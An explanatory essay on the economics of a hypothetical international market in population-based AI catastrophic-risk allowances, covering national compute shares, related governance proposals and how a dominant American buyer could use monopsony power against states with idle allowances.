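# Market power in trading national AI risk allowances when only a few AI powers would buy

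## What a risk allowance is and why competition matters to its price

Emissions trading uses a market to limit pollution. A government caps the total amount of a pollutant that factories may release, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets the factories buy and sell them. The European Union has run the best-known scheme, for greenhouse gases, since 2005. Some researchers have recently asked whether a similar market could limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In a more ambitious, worldwide version, states would agree on a ceiling for the total catastrophic risk that AI development may impose, meaning the chance of mass death or human extinction. They would then divide the ceiling among themselves by population and trade their shares.

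Only a few states are home to the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and most of the world's people live elsewhere. Most of the permits would therefore start out with states that have no use for them, and one or two large buyers would face many sellers. The textbook case for permit trading assumes that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence the price. That assumption is hard to believe with one or two buyers, and much of what economists like about trading depends on it.

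### What states would trade

A risk allowance is a permit to impose a stated amount of estimated catastrophic risk from AI during a set period, such as a year. The amount might be one chance in a million of a catastrophe, though the size of the unit doesn't affect the economics. An international body would first choose the cap, which is the total number of allowances for the period. A total probability can be divided into units because small, independent probabilities can be added with very little error. Two projects that each carry one chance in a million of a catastrophe together carry almost exactly two chances in a million. This would work less well if the risks were large, or if one developer's model made another's more dangerous.

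The body would then divide the cap in proportion to population. A state with 3 percent of the world's people would receive 3 percent of the allowances, its per-capita national share. The argument for this is that a catastrophe would reach people everywhere, whether or not their country built the system that caused it, so everyone has an equal claim to payment for bearing the risk.

Regulators would estimate the risk that each developer in a state's territory imposed over the period, and the state would have to hand in allowances equal to the total. A state whose total estimated risk, *e*, is larger than its share of allowances, *a*, is a net buyer and has to find *e* − *a* more. If *e* is smaller than *a*, the state is a net seller with *a* − *e* to spare. For a state without any frontier developers, *e* is zero or close to it, so nearly all of its share consists of idle allowances, which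 the holder has no use for at any price.

A state would sell allowances by transferring them to the buyer in a central registry in return for money. Each allowance covers one unit of risk once, no matter who holds it, so trade cannot raise total risk above the cap. It can raise the total towards the cap, because without trade the spare allowances would go unused and the world would run less risk than the cap permits. Economists tend to count an unused allowance as waste, though someone who cares only about safety may well be glad of it.

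All of this assumes an agreed estimate of the risk, but experts disagree widely. According to an article in Lawfare, the median respondent in a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent, while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. A market would need a separate estimate for each developer that both buyers and sellers accept, which would be even harder to get.

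### The nearest proposals

No such market exists, and nobody seems to have published a plan for one with tradable national shares. Weisbach (2023) observes in *Regulatory Trading* that regulators make little use of trading outside environmental and natural-resource law, apart from isolated cases such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. Several writers have proposed schemes for AI, though, that share some features of such a market.

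*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes "risk-weighted" permits for compute, the processing power that AI developers use. A regulator would decide which training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) count as high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them, and issue permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would help set a multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computation than a careless one. Compute multiplied by a weight for danger is a crude estimate of risk, so if the evaluators got the weights right, these permits would come fairly close to risk allowances. Christoph does not claim this himself. He writes that "compute is not harm" and wants the permits to be one of several layers of regulation.

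The bigger difference is that Christoph's permits belong to developers. He would spend auction revenue on audit capacity and evaluation infrastructure in countries that lack them, but those countries would have nothing of their own to sell and would depend on other people's decisions about the money.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) also want a market, but because they worry about wasted electricity and about small companies and academics who cannot afford to compete. Their allowances do not measure catastrophic risk. A governing body would give companies free allowances of electrical power for inference, which means running finished models for users. The scheme would exclude training because they fear that a blanket cap would damage research. Each company's allocation would equal the amount of computation it performs, times an efficiency benchmark (the power needed per operation),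 times an adjustment factor. A company that uses less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left over, which it could sell or save for later years.

Under this formula the heaviest users receive the most, so OpenAI would start with far more allowances than a start-up, and probably with close to what it needs. Dividing allowances by population would instead give the states with the largest AI industries fewer than they need. The benchmark formula also lets the total number of allowances grow as companies compute more, unless the governing body tightens the benchmark fast enough. That growth may be tolerable when the aim is efficiency, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to limit the risk of catastrophe.

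*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that is much closer in purpose. Every state that joined would ban AI systems, civilian or military, whose development took more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 would have to show that they follow safeguards, and the member states would review the upper threshold at least once a year. Bornstein and Bedi describe the training of leading models as approaching 10^27 operations, about a thousand times the treaty's upper limit. But that limit applies to each system separately. A country could build a hundred systems just under it, and there is no total for states to divide or trade.

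The newest relevant proposal is Plan A in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's rules on permits. Countries cap their total production of robots and compute. Companies buy permits at auction and trade them freely, and the state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues regard this as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that finances a basic income.

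Plan A contains national caps. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a US cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). The reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-capita limit would shrink China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. In the quoted rules, however, companies trade permits for hardware with each other, and there is no mention of one state selling part of its cap to another.

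*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a web page without a named author, is the only sketch in which participants trade something like risk itself. Society picks an acceptable total AI risk and divides it among sectors such as healthcare and finance, then among organisations. Safer organisations may sell spare "trust margin" to the others. The page is more a list of analogies with carbon budgets than a worked-out plan, and states play no part in the AI version.

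### Price-takers, and why the first division might not matter

Suppose no state is large enough to influence the market. Each is then a price-taker, a trader that acts as if its own trades do not move the price, as a shopper does when buying a loaf of bread. In 1972 the economist W. David Montgomery proved that if every trader in a market for pollution licences is a price-taker, the licences end up where they are worth most, no matter who received them first.

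The reasoning is short. Let *B*(*e*) be what a state gains from AI development that imposes risk *e*, and let *p* be the price of an allowance. After buying what it lacks or selling what it can spare, the state is left with

*B*(*e*) − *p*(*e* − *a*) = *B*(*e*) − *pe* + *pa*.

The last term, *pa*, is the market value of the state's original share, a sum that doesn't depend on what the state does next. The state will therefore let its developers expand until one more unit of risk would bring in exactly *p*, whatever its share *a*. Every other state that uses allowances stops at the same *p*. Nobody without an allowance then values it more than its holder does, so no further trade could create a gain, and the original division of allowances affects only who pays whom.

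Bornstein and Bedi's model contains an example of this, although they do not remark on it. In their model a company chooses how much computation *x* to run, at a running cost *c* per unit, and can buy or sell allowances at a price *p* per unit of computation. (The letters *c* and *p* replace theirs.) Its best choice is

*x*\* = (*k* / (*c* + *p*))^(1/(*k* + 1)),

where *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves the company's results. The company's free allocation appears nowhere in the formula. It only determines how many allowances the company has left to sell, or must buy, once it has settled on *x*\*. Bornstein and Bedi get this result because they hold *p* constant: however much their company trades, the price stays where it was.

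This would be very convenient for a scheme of per-capita shares. Diplomats could divide the cap as they think fair, and trade would then make the allocation efficient. A populous state with no AI industry could receive a large share, and developers who would make better use of its allowances could still buy them.

### Market power

Fairness and efficiency can no longer be separated once some traders have market power, the ability to move the price to their own advantage by trading more or less, as the only petrol station on a long desert road can. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, uses the term for large players who can move prices alone or together. A large buyer of allowances knows that each extra purchase raises the price of all the others it needs. How much this matters to the buyer depends on how many allowances it has to buy, and therefore on how many it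 received at the start. The initial division therefore affects how many allowances the buyer uses, as Robert Hahn first showed formally in 1984.

Dividing allowances by population makes this problem worse because it would give the states with the largest AI industries far fewer than they want to use. If those states hold back their purchases, the price falls, and the states that were supposed to earn money by selling their shares earn less. Some allowances may also never reach developers who would have paid more than the sellers were asking.

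A monopsony is a market with a single buyer that uses its market power. The only hospital in a remote town is roughly in this position when it hires nurses, who would have to move away to find another employer. An oligopsony is a market with a few large buyers, as when three or four supermarket chains buy most of a country's milk. The number of buyers alone does not determine whether the chains compete for the farmers' milk.

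Buyers or sellers who coordinate to move the price form a cartel. Antique dealers form a buyers' cartel when they agree before an auction not to bid against each other, and taxi drivers at a small railway station form a sellers' cartel when they agree on a minimum fare. In a market for risk allowances, the large AI powers might try to form a buyers' cartel, and the many states with unused allowances might try to form a sellers' cartel.

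Governments might still influence the price if they passed their allowances on to companies and let the companies trade. In the case of carbon, Montero argues that a government can hold the world price down by subsidising cleaner technology at home, because its companies then need fewer permits, or push the price up by taxing permit exports. An AI power could similarly hold the price down by licensing fewer large training runs, or by paying for safety work that lowers its developers' estimated risk. The safety work would be welcome for other reasons, and Montero asks how one could tell a policy aimed at the price from ordinary domestic politics. Trade between companies doesn't guarantee competition either. In the US market for sulfur permits, four firms received 43 percent of the allocation for 1995–99.

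### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments have traded national allowances before, under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, usually set as a percentage of their 1990 emissions, and received one allowance for every tonne within the limit. A government with allowances to spare could sell them to one that was short. Russia and Ukraine had negotiated limits equal to their full 1990 emissions, but the collapse of Soviet-era industry had already cut their emissions far below that level, leaving both with an enormous surplus that no climate policy had produced. Critics called this surplus "hot air" and objected that selling it would let the buyers emit more without anyone else emitting less than they would have anyway. The allowances were also unevenly divided. Montero puts Russia's share at a fifth of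 the industrialised countries' permits and that of the United States at a third. The United States never ratified the treaty, so the country that many had expected to be the largest buyer stayed out. Hot air is the closest precedent for idle allowances, though Russia and Ukraine still needed a large part of their allocation for their own power stations and factories. A state without frontier AI would need almost none of its share and could in principle offer nearly all of it for sale.

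## Which states would have to buy and which could sell

A state would have to buy allowances if its developers imposed more risk than its per-capita national share covers. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, and JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts India at about 1.48 billion, China at 1.41 billion and the United States at 350 million. On these figures, India would receive about 18 of every 100 allowances, China 17 and the United States 4. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has slightly lower figures for the United States and the world, which also give an American share of 4 percent.

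The risk is much harder to work out, because nobody has estimated it country by country. Compute is the obvious stand-in, because developers cannot train or run dangerous models without it and researchers have at least tried to count it. But it is a crude measure, since a data centre that recommends videos uses a lot of compute and probably adds very little to the risk of a catastrophe.

### How much compute each country has

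In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published national estimates that combine customs records with data on domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares cover several years of deliveries, but recent deliveries count most because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

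Older figures, from May 2025, cover clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, notes that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent many clusters remotely.

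China's share looks smaller when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, background to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the same ownership data but measures electrical power, and gets about 11 percent. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so the higher figure overstates China's share of computing capacity.

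Smuggling could matter because American export controls keep the best chips out of China's legal market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how much computing power has been smuggled in. One starts from indictments and press reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by how much each sells. Together, they suggest that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Adding it to the 5 percent of the world's stock that Chinese companies own gives about 8 percent, and using the top of the range gives about 13 percent.

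Chinese customs records may already include some of the smuggled chips, so it is less clear how much to add to the customs-based 10 percent. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the 10 percent included none of the smuggled chips, adding the central estimate would bring China to 13 percent, and adding the top of the range would bring it to 18 percent, just above its share of the world's population.

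| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population, July 2026 | 4% | 17% |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Compute owned plus central smuggling estimate | not estimated | about 8% |

Suppose the cap cut AI development by the same percentage everywhere, so that each state used allowances in proportion to its compute. On the customs-based figures, the United States would use 72 of every 100 allowances, China 10 and the rest of the world 18. The United States would have to buy 68, while China could sell 7 and the rest of the world 61. On the cluster figures, China could sell only 2.

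If need follows total compute, the United States would be the only large buyer. China would be a small net seller, although most people would expect it to bid against the United States. India would probably be the largest seller. It has 18 percent of the world's people, but even if Indian companies complete the 5 gigawatts of large projects that Europe 2031 lists, it would have little more than 1 percent of the roughly 370 gigawatts forecast for the world in 2031.

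This result depends partly on the assumption of equal cuts. If Chinese developers valued an extra allowance more than American ones did, perhaps because they were trying to catch up, they would cut back less, and China might well use more than its 17.

### What would make China a buyer

If the scheme covered only frontier models, states other than the United States and China would need almost no allowances, which would leave more for these two. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. Having more allowances available would not by itself make China a buyer. If the two countries divided the whole cap in proportion to their total compute, China would use 12 allowances on the customs-based figures and just under 17 on the cluster figures.

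Total compute is a poor guide to frontier work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all of them American, probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for fields such as biology. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for these five companies that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, covering research, training and inference.

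China has roughly 2 million in total, if the smuggled chips are a third of its stock. If Chinese developers devoted all of that to frontier work, they would account for about a quarter of the combined total, and China would have to buy. If they devoted half of it, their share would be 14 percent, and China would still be a seller. China would become a buyer if they devoted a little above 60 percent. This rough calculation leaves out whatever Chinese developers rent abroad, which would push China towards buying.

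Counting models instead would make China look like a much larger user. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. If every model needed the same number of allowances, China would use nearly a third of the cap. But American models appear to take more compute to train, although outsiders don't have the companies' own figures, so this method would probably overstate China's share of the risk.

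Regulators could also charge more allowances for weaker safeguards, as in Christoph's proposal for risk-weighted permits. Let *m* be the number of allowances that a unit of Chinese compute requires for each one that a unit of compute elsewhere requires. If China has 10 percent of the compute, its share of the total need is

10*m* / (90 + 10*m*).

This exceeds 17 percent once *m* is greater than about 1.8. If China starts from the 15 percent in the cluster data, a multiplier of 1.2 is enough, but if it starts from the 5 percent in the ownership data, the multiplier would have to be 3.9. Nobody knows what an honest evaluation would find, and the multiplier could even be below 1, because the most capable models, most of which are American, may impose the most risk per unit of compute. Since the multiplier would decide whether China paid or received money, it would be very difficult to keep it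 out of diplomatic negotiations.

Growth in China's chip supply looks less likely to make China a buyer soon. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, but that is again a share of electrical power. If Chinese chips stayed as inefficient as they are now, it would amount to only 6 or 7 percent of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Looser American export controls could increase China's chip supply faster than Huawei could.

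China's population share will also shrink. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* reports that the UN expects the country to have 633 million people in 2100, about 6 percent of the world total. If an international body regularly updated the shares, China would eventually become a buyer even if its part in AI never grew, but this would take decades.

China is therefore a seller on the simplest reading of the figures, but a buyer under several rules that negotiators might reasonably choose. A model that treats China only as a seller or only as a buyer would miss a large part of the problem.

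### Smaller buyers

If countries needed allowances in proportion to their compute, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea would all be buyers, but together they would buy only about 2 of every 100 allowances. Europe 2031 lists a 5-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates and three in Saudi Arabia totaling 3.5 gigawatts. Together these projects would make up a little over 2 percent of the forecast world total for 2031, while the two countries have about half a percent of the world's people. South Korea has 4 gigawatts planned and 0.6 percent of the world's people.

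Even that count may be too high. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks orders for Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips and classes just under 5 percent of them as deployed and roughly 80 percent as only announced. Epoch AI also lists American companies among the intended users of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the duty to hand in allowances fell on the developer's home country, much of the Gulf's demand would count as American.

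Japan would receive about 1.5 allowances for its 122 million people. It has only a small share of the compute in the cluster data, but CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's index of state-backed AI projects, finds that Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. That figure includes plans that governments have only announced, so it is weak evidence of how much compute Japan will have. Japan might need one or two more allowances.

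Europe could matter more as a buyer. Europe 2031 puts its present share of compute at roughly 5 percent, slightly less than the 6 percent of the world's people who live in the European Union, Britain and Norway, so Europe would have about as many allowances as it needed. The forecast is for its share of compute to rise to 8 percent in 2028 and then slip back. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, European governments decide to build much more, and the share reaches 15 percent by 2031. Europe would then have to buy around 9 allowances, provided its governments bought together, and on some of the assumptions above it would be a bigger customer than China. Europe 2031 presents this as a possibility that depends on a change of policy.

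None of these buyers would buy nearly as many allowances as the United States. They would give sellers an alternative, but only for a small part of the sellers' allowances.

### A running example

A numerical example makes it easier to compare kinds of competition. In this one, 100 allowances are divided by population, so the United States receives 4, China 17 and the rest of the world 79. All the other values are invented. The rest of the world needs 20 of its allowances, which is close to its 18 percent share of compute in the customs-based figures. It keeps those 20 whatever the price, and its other 59 are idle.

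The United States values its *q*th allowance at 100 − *q*, in some unit of money. Its tenth allowance is worth 90 and its sixtieth only 40, because developers use the first allowances for their most valuable projects. Traders can split allowances, so the answers need not be whole numbers.

In the one-buyer case, China uses exactly 17 allowances and stays out of the market. Suppose that everyone else is a price-taker. The sellers have no use for their 59 idle allowances, so they will sell all of them at any price above zero. The United States ends up with

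4 + 59 = 63 allowances.

Its sixty-third allowance is worth 100 − 63 = 37 to it, and this is the competitive price. At a price of 30 the United States would want 70 allowances in all and would try to buy 66, but sellers have only 59, so competing American buyers would bid the price up. At 45 it would want only 51 more, and some sellers would cut their price to find a customer. At 37 it wants exactly 59, and the sellers receive

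59 × 37 = 2,183.

In the two-buyer case, China values its *q*th allowance at 100 − 2*q*. This value falls twice as fast as the United States' does, as one would expect of a smaller AI industry. But China's seventeenth allowance is worth 66, far more than 37, so China will want to buy.

At a price *p*, the United States uses allowances until 100 − *q* = *p*, which gives it 100 − *p* in total. China uses them until 100 − 2*q* = *p*, which gives it (100 − *p*)/2. The rest of the world uses 20, and total use has to equal the cap:

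(100 − *p*) + (100 − *p*)/2 + 20 = 100.

The left side simplifies to 1.5 × (100 − *p*) + 20, so 100 − *p* = 80/1.5 = 53.3 and *p* is about 46.7. The United States uses 53.3 allowances and has to buy 49.3 of them. China uses 26.7 and has to buy 9.7. Together they buy the same 59 idle allowances as before, and the sellers receive 59 × 46.67, or about 2,753.

| | One-buyer case | Two-buyer case |
|---|---|---|
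| Competitive price | 37 | 46.7 |
| United States buys | 59 | 49.3 |
| China buys | 0 | 9.7 |
| Sellers receive | 2,183 | about 2,753 |

When China enters the market, the sellers earn 570 more, an increase of about a quarter, although they sell the same number of allowances. The United States pays about 2,302 for 49.3 allowances; without China, it could have bought 59 for 2,183. It would therefore have a financial reason to want China out of the market even if there were no military rivalry.

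The two-buyer case uses a high estimate of the strength of China's AI industry. China ends up with 27 percent of the allowances, well above any of the compute figures and slightly above its share if it put all its chips into frontier work. If its industry were weaker than this, China would buy less, and the price would be between 37 and 46.7.

### States or companies as buyers

In both cases the buyers take the price as given. This assumption is less plausible when the American side consists of a few large companies rather than many independent ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter.

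OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a scheme that charged developers would charge them rather than the companies that own the chips. According to the medians in Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the chips, OpenAI accounts for 28 percent of what the five big developers use, Google DeepMind for 26, Anthropic for 19, Meta for 16 and SpaceXAI for 10. The error ranges overlap a good deal, so the order could be different. Whether the scheme charged owners or developers, about five American companies would do most of the buying. They would have strong reasons to bid against each other, because an allowance that OpenAI passed up could help Google.

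Their rivalry would do little for the sellers if Washington controlled the terms of purchase. Following Jaffe and Stavins, Montero expects a world carbon market to consist of imperfectly linked national and regional markets, with each government deciding through its domestic policies how open its market is to the others. Besides paying for safety work at home, an American government could likewise tax or limit purchases of risk allowances from abroad. It would also have a motive to do so. Hahn showed that a large trader has no market power if it receives exactly as many allowances as it would use in a competitive market, but in the one-buyer case the United States receives 4 and would use 63.

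American companies might try to get around such a policy by moving. If each state has to cover the risk from developers in its own territory, a company could set up its laboratory in a country with idle allowances and use them there instead of importing them. Companies already build data centres far from their headquarters. But the US government could make this difficult, since its export controls also apply to the chips the laboratory would need. Other governments are less able to act independently. More than three-fifths of the state-backed projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

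The running example shows that the number of companies may matter little. Suppose that in the one-buyer case the American government charges its companies a tax of 10 on every allowance they buy abroad. The companies are still willing to pay 37 in total for the last of the 59 allowances, so they now offer the sellers 27. The sellers accept, because the allowances are useless to them at home. All 59 are still sold, and the US Treasury collects 590 that would otherwise have gone to the sellers. The result is the same with five American companies or five hundred. The companies would also have little reason to lobby against the tax, since an allowance costs them 37 either way.

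## One dominant buyer

Nothing in the invented example would keep the American government from setting the tax above 10. At a tax of 36, its companies could still offer foreign sellers 1 for each allowance, the sellers would still accept, and the Treasury would collect 59 × 36 = 2,124. In the standard theory of market power, a large buyer is more cautious about pushing the price down, because fewer people normally sell at a lower price. Here the sellers have no use for their idle allowances, so they would sell even at a price of 1.

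### Hahn's model

The standard model comes from Hahn's doctoral thesis on sulfur pollution in Los Angeles, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981). Hahn later published the model in an article, *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). One trader is large enough to move the price, and all the others take the price as given. The market lasts for one period, and every trade happens at the same price.

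The price-takers behave as they would in a competitive market, so when the price rises they use fewer allowances and have more to sell. Let *S*(*p*) be the total number they are willing to sell at price *p*.

The large trader knows how the others will respond, and it picks the price that suits it best. If it received *a* allowances and buys *S*(*p*) more, it can impose risk *e* = *a* + *S*(*p*). After paying for its purchases, it is left with

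*B*(*a* + *S*(*p*)) − *p* × *S*(*p*),

where *B* is again the gain from AI development. Suppose it offers a slightly higher price. This brings in some extra allowances, *S*′(*p*) for each unit by which the price rises, and each of them is worth *B*′(*e*) − *p* more to the trader than it costs. But the trader also has to pay more for the *e* − *a* allowances that it was going to buy anyway. At the best price the two effects cancel out:

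(*B*′(*e*) − *p*) × *S*′(*p*) = *e* − *a*.

Hahn writes this first-order condition in terms of the cost of reducing pollution, but it has the same content. Dividing by *S*′(*p*) gives

*B*′(*e*) − *p* = (*e* − *a*) / *S*′(*p*).

The left side is the gap between what the last allowance is worth to the large trader and its price. For price-takers this gap is always zero. For the large trader it is zero only if *e* = *a*, when it neither buys nor sells. A large trader that uses more allowances than it received stops buying while another allowance would still be worth more to it than the price. A large seller sells too few, keeping allowances that others value more highly.

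Hahn shows that market power vanishes only when the large trader's initial allocation equals the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. The waste grows as the allocation moves away from that number in either direction. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of market power, because even a very large polluter gains nothing by moving the price if it already has the permits it needs.

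In the one-buyer case, per-capita shares would leave the United States far from that point, with 4 allowances instead of 63. Hahn calls the case where price-takers receive every permit pure monopsony, and dividing the allowances by population comes close to it.

If the need for allowances followed total compute, China would use between 10 and 17 of its 17 allowances, so it may be near the point where market power disappears. Even with the world's second-largest AI industry, it could have few allowances left to sell and therefore almost no reason to move the price.

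In principle, negotiators could remove American market power by giving the United States 63 allowances at the start. Montero doubts that regulators could usually do this, because they rarely know enough about each trader's costs, and politics would keep them from adjusting the allocation as those costs changed. A more basic objection for risk allowances is that someone would have to defend giving 63 percent of the cap to 4 percent of the world's people, and the other countries would have nothing left to sell.

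### The markdown

The buyer's purchases, *e* − *a*, are the same thing as *S*(*p*). Dividing Hahn's condition by the price therefore gives

(*B*′(*e*) − *p*) / *p* = *S*(*p*) / (*p* × *S*′(*p*)) = 1/ε.

The left side is the markdown, which is the allowance's value to the buyer minus its price, divided by the price. ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of allowances on offer rises when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 2, the markdown is 50 percent, so the buyer might pay 20 for an allowance worth 30 to it. If the elasticity is one half, the markdown is 200 percent, and the buyer pays 20 for an allowance worth 60 to it.

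Elasticity of supply measures how much the quantity sellers offer changes with the price. If sellers have other good uses for their allowances, many will stop selling when the price drops, and the buyer will lose much of the quantity it wanted. The buyer can push the price down a long way and lose very few allowances when sellers have no good alternative.

Labour economists use the same ratio to measure the power of employers. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) finds that most estimates of the markdown lie between 15 and 50 percent, so wages would rise by about that much if employers lost this power. In the paper's model, a powerful employer pays all its workers the same wage. It hires too few people because it has to give everyone else a raise to attract one more.

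It is tempting to conclude that the largest markdowns do the most damage to the economy as a whole, but this is wrong. Townsend (2026), in *Monopsonistic Distortions under Elastic Labor Supply*, considers a single employer and finds that the waste is roughly

½ × (competitive wage bill) × ε / (1 + ε)².

If the elasticity of labor supply is 1, the waste is 12.5 percent of the wage bill. It falls to about 4 percent if the elasticity is 10, because the employer can hardly lower the wage. It is also about 4 percent if the elasticity is 0.1, because the employer cuts the wage drastically but few workers leave, so almost everyone keeps the same job for less money. The formula is an approximation that works best for small wage cuts, so these percentages are rough, but the waste does approach zero as the elasticity does.

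### What idle allowances change

Hahn assumes that every price-taker would use at least slightly more permits whenever the price fell, until it reached zero. States without frontier developers don't fit this assumption. In the one-buyer case, the rest of the world offers 59 allowances whether the price is 37, 10 or 0.01. The elasticity and *S*′(*p*) are both zero at every positive price, so no positive price satisfies Hahn's condition, because the buyer could always pay less and receive just as many allowances.

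The United States therefore buys all 59 allowances at a price barely above zero. It has no reason to buy fewer, because the last one is worth 37 to it and costs almost nothing.

| One-buyer case (invented values) | Competition | Buyer uses its market power |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 37 | almost 0 |
| United States buys | 59 | 59 |
| Gain to the United States | 1,740.5 | almost 3,923.5 |
| Gain to the sellers | 2,183 | almost 0 |
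| Total gain | 3,923.5 | 3,923.5 |

The same developers use the same allowances in both columns, so nothing is wasted. The only difference is that 2,183 has moved from the sellers to the buyer.

In Hahn's model the large trader picks the price. A government would need some way to do this, such as a tax on purchases from abroad or a limit on imports. Suppose 59 allowances are for sale and Washington lets its companies import only 58. Each seller will undercut the others to avoid being left with the unsold allowance, until the price is close to zero. Ellerman and Sue Wing found in *Supplementarity* that import ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol would work like monopsony even if every buyer and seller took the price as given. In this example, the United States would give up one allowance, worth about 37 to it, and save 2,183. The benefit would go to its companies if Washington gave the import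 licences away, or to the Treasury if it auctioned them.

Hahn was cautious about how well a real buyer could use its power. The buyer would have to know the other traders' demand over a wide range of prices, and later resale of the permits would complicate its plans. He called it "a little premature" to conclude that large buyers would hold back. Idle allowances make the buyer's task much easier, because it doesn't need to estimate anyone's demand. It only needs to know that the sellers have no use for their allowances, and a country's lack of frontier developers is hard to hide.

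### Sellers with some use of their own

In the running example, the rest of the world keeps exactly 20 allowances whatever the price. In reality, some of the smaller developers would cut back if the price were high enough, and their governments could then sell more. To allow for this, suppose, again with invented values, that the rest of the world's *q*th allowance is worth 40 − 2*q* to it. The first is worth 38, the tenth 20 and the twentieth nothing.

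At a price of zero these states still use 20 and sell 59. At a price *p* they use allowances until 40 − 2*q* = *p*, which comes to 20 − *p*/2, so they offer

59 + *p*/2.

If the United States takes the price *p* as given, it wants to buy 96 − *p* allowances. Demand equals supply at a price of about 24.7, where 71.3 allowances are traded.

A buyer that uses its market power stops at 59 allowances, for which it pays almost nothing. To buy a sixtieth, it would have to raise the price to 2. Because it pays every seller the same price, its total bill would rise to 120, and the extra allowance is worth only 36 to it.

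The sixtieth allowance is clearly a bad deal for the United States because the first 59 were practically free. In an ordinary market, a buyer already pays a positive price and takes into account that buying more raises it. Here, the added cost from higher prices jumps from almost nothing to 118 per allowance just past 59 (a price slope of 2, times 59 allowances), while each further allowance is worth only 37. That value would have to be more than three times as high before the United States bought anything beyond the idle supply.

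This time there is some waste. Between the 59th allowance and the 71.3rd, each is worth more to the United States than to its owner, and the difference shrinks steadily from 37 to zero. The lost gain is a triangle:

½ × 12.3 × 37 ≈ 228.

Compared with competition, the sellers lose about 1,607 and the buyer gains about 1,379. The net loss of about 228 is 5.5 percent of the 4,152 in gains that trade would create under competition. This loss does not reduce risk, because the sellers' own developers use the 12.3 allowances that the buyer doesn't buy, and total risk stays at the cap.

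The buyer will sometimes buy more than the idle supply. If the sellers' own uses were worth only 10 − *q*/2, they would sell more allowances for a very small increase in price, and the United States would buy 62.75 at a price of about 1.9. Under competition it would buy all 79. The waste would be about 312, more than before, because the unsold allowances are worth so little to their owners.

The first version, with values of 40 − 2*q*, also shows how much the initial division would have to change before the sellers earned anything. Suppose negotiators moved allowances from the rest of the world to the United States:

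| United States receives | It buys | Price | It uses | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | almost 0 | 63 | 228 |
| 44.5 | 18.5 | almost 0 | 63 | 228 |
| 60 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 69.2 | 56 |
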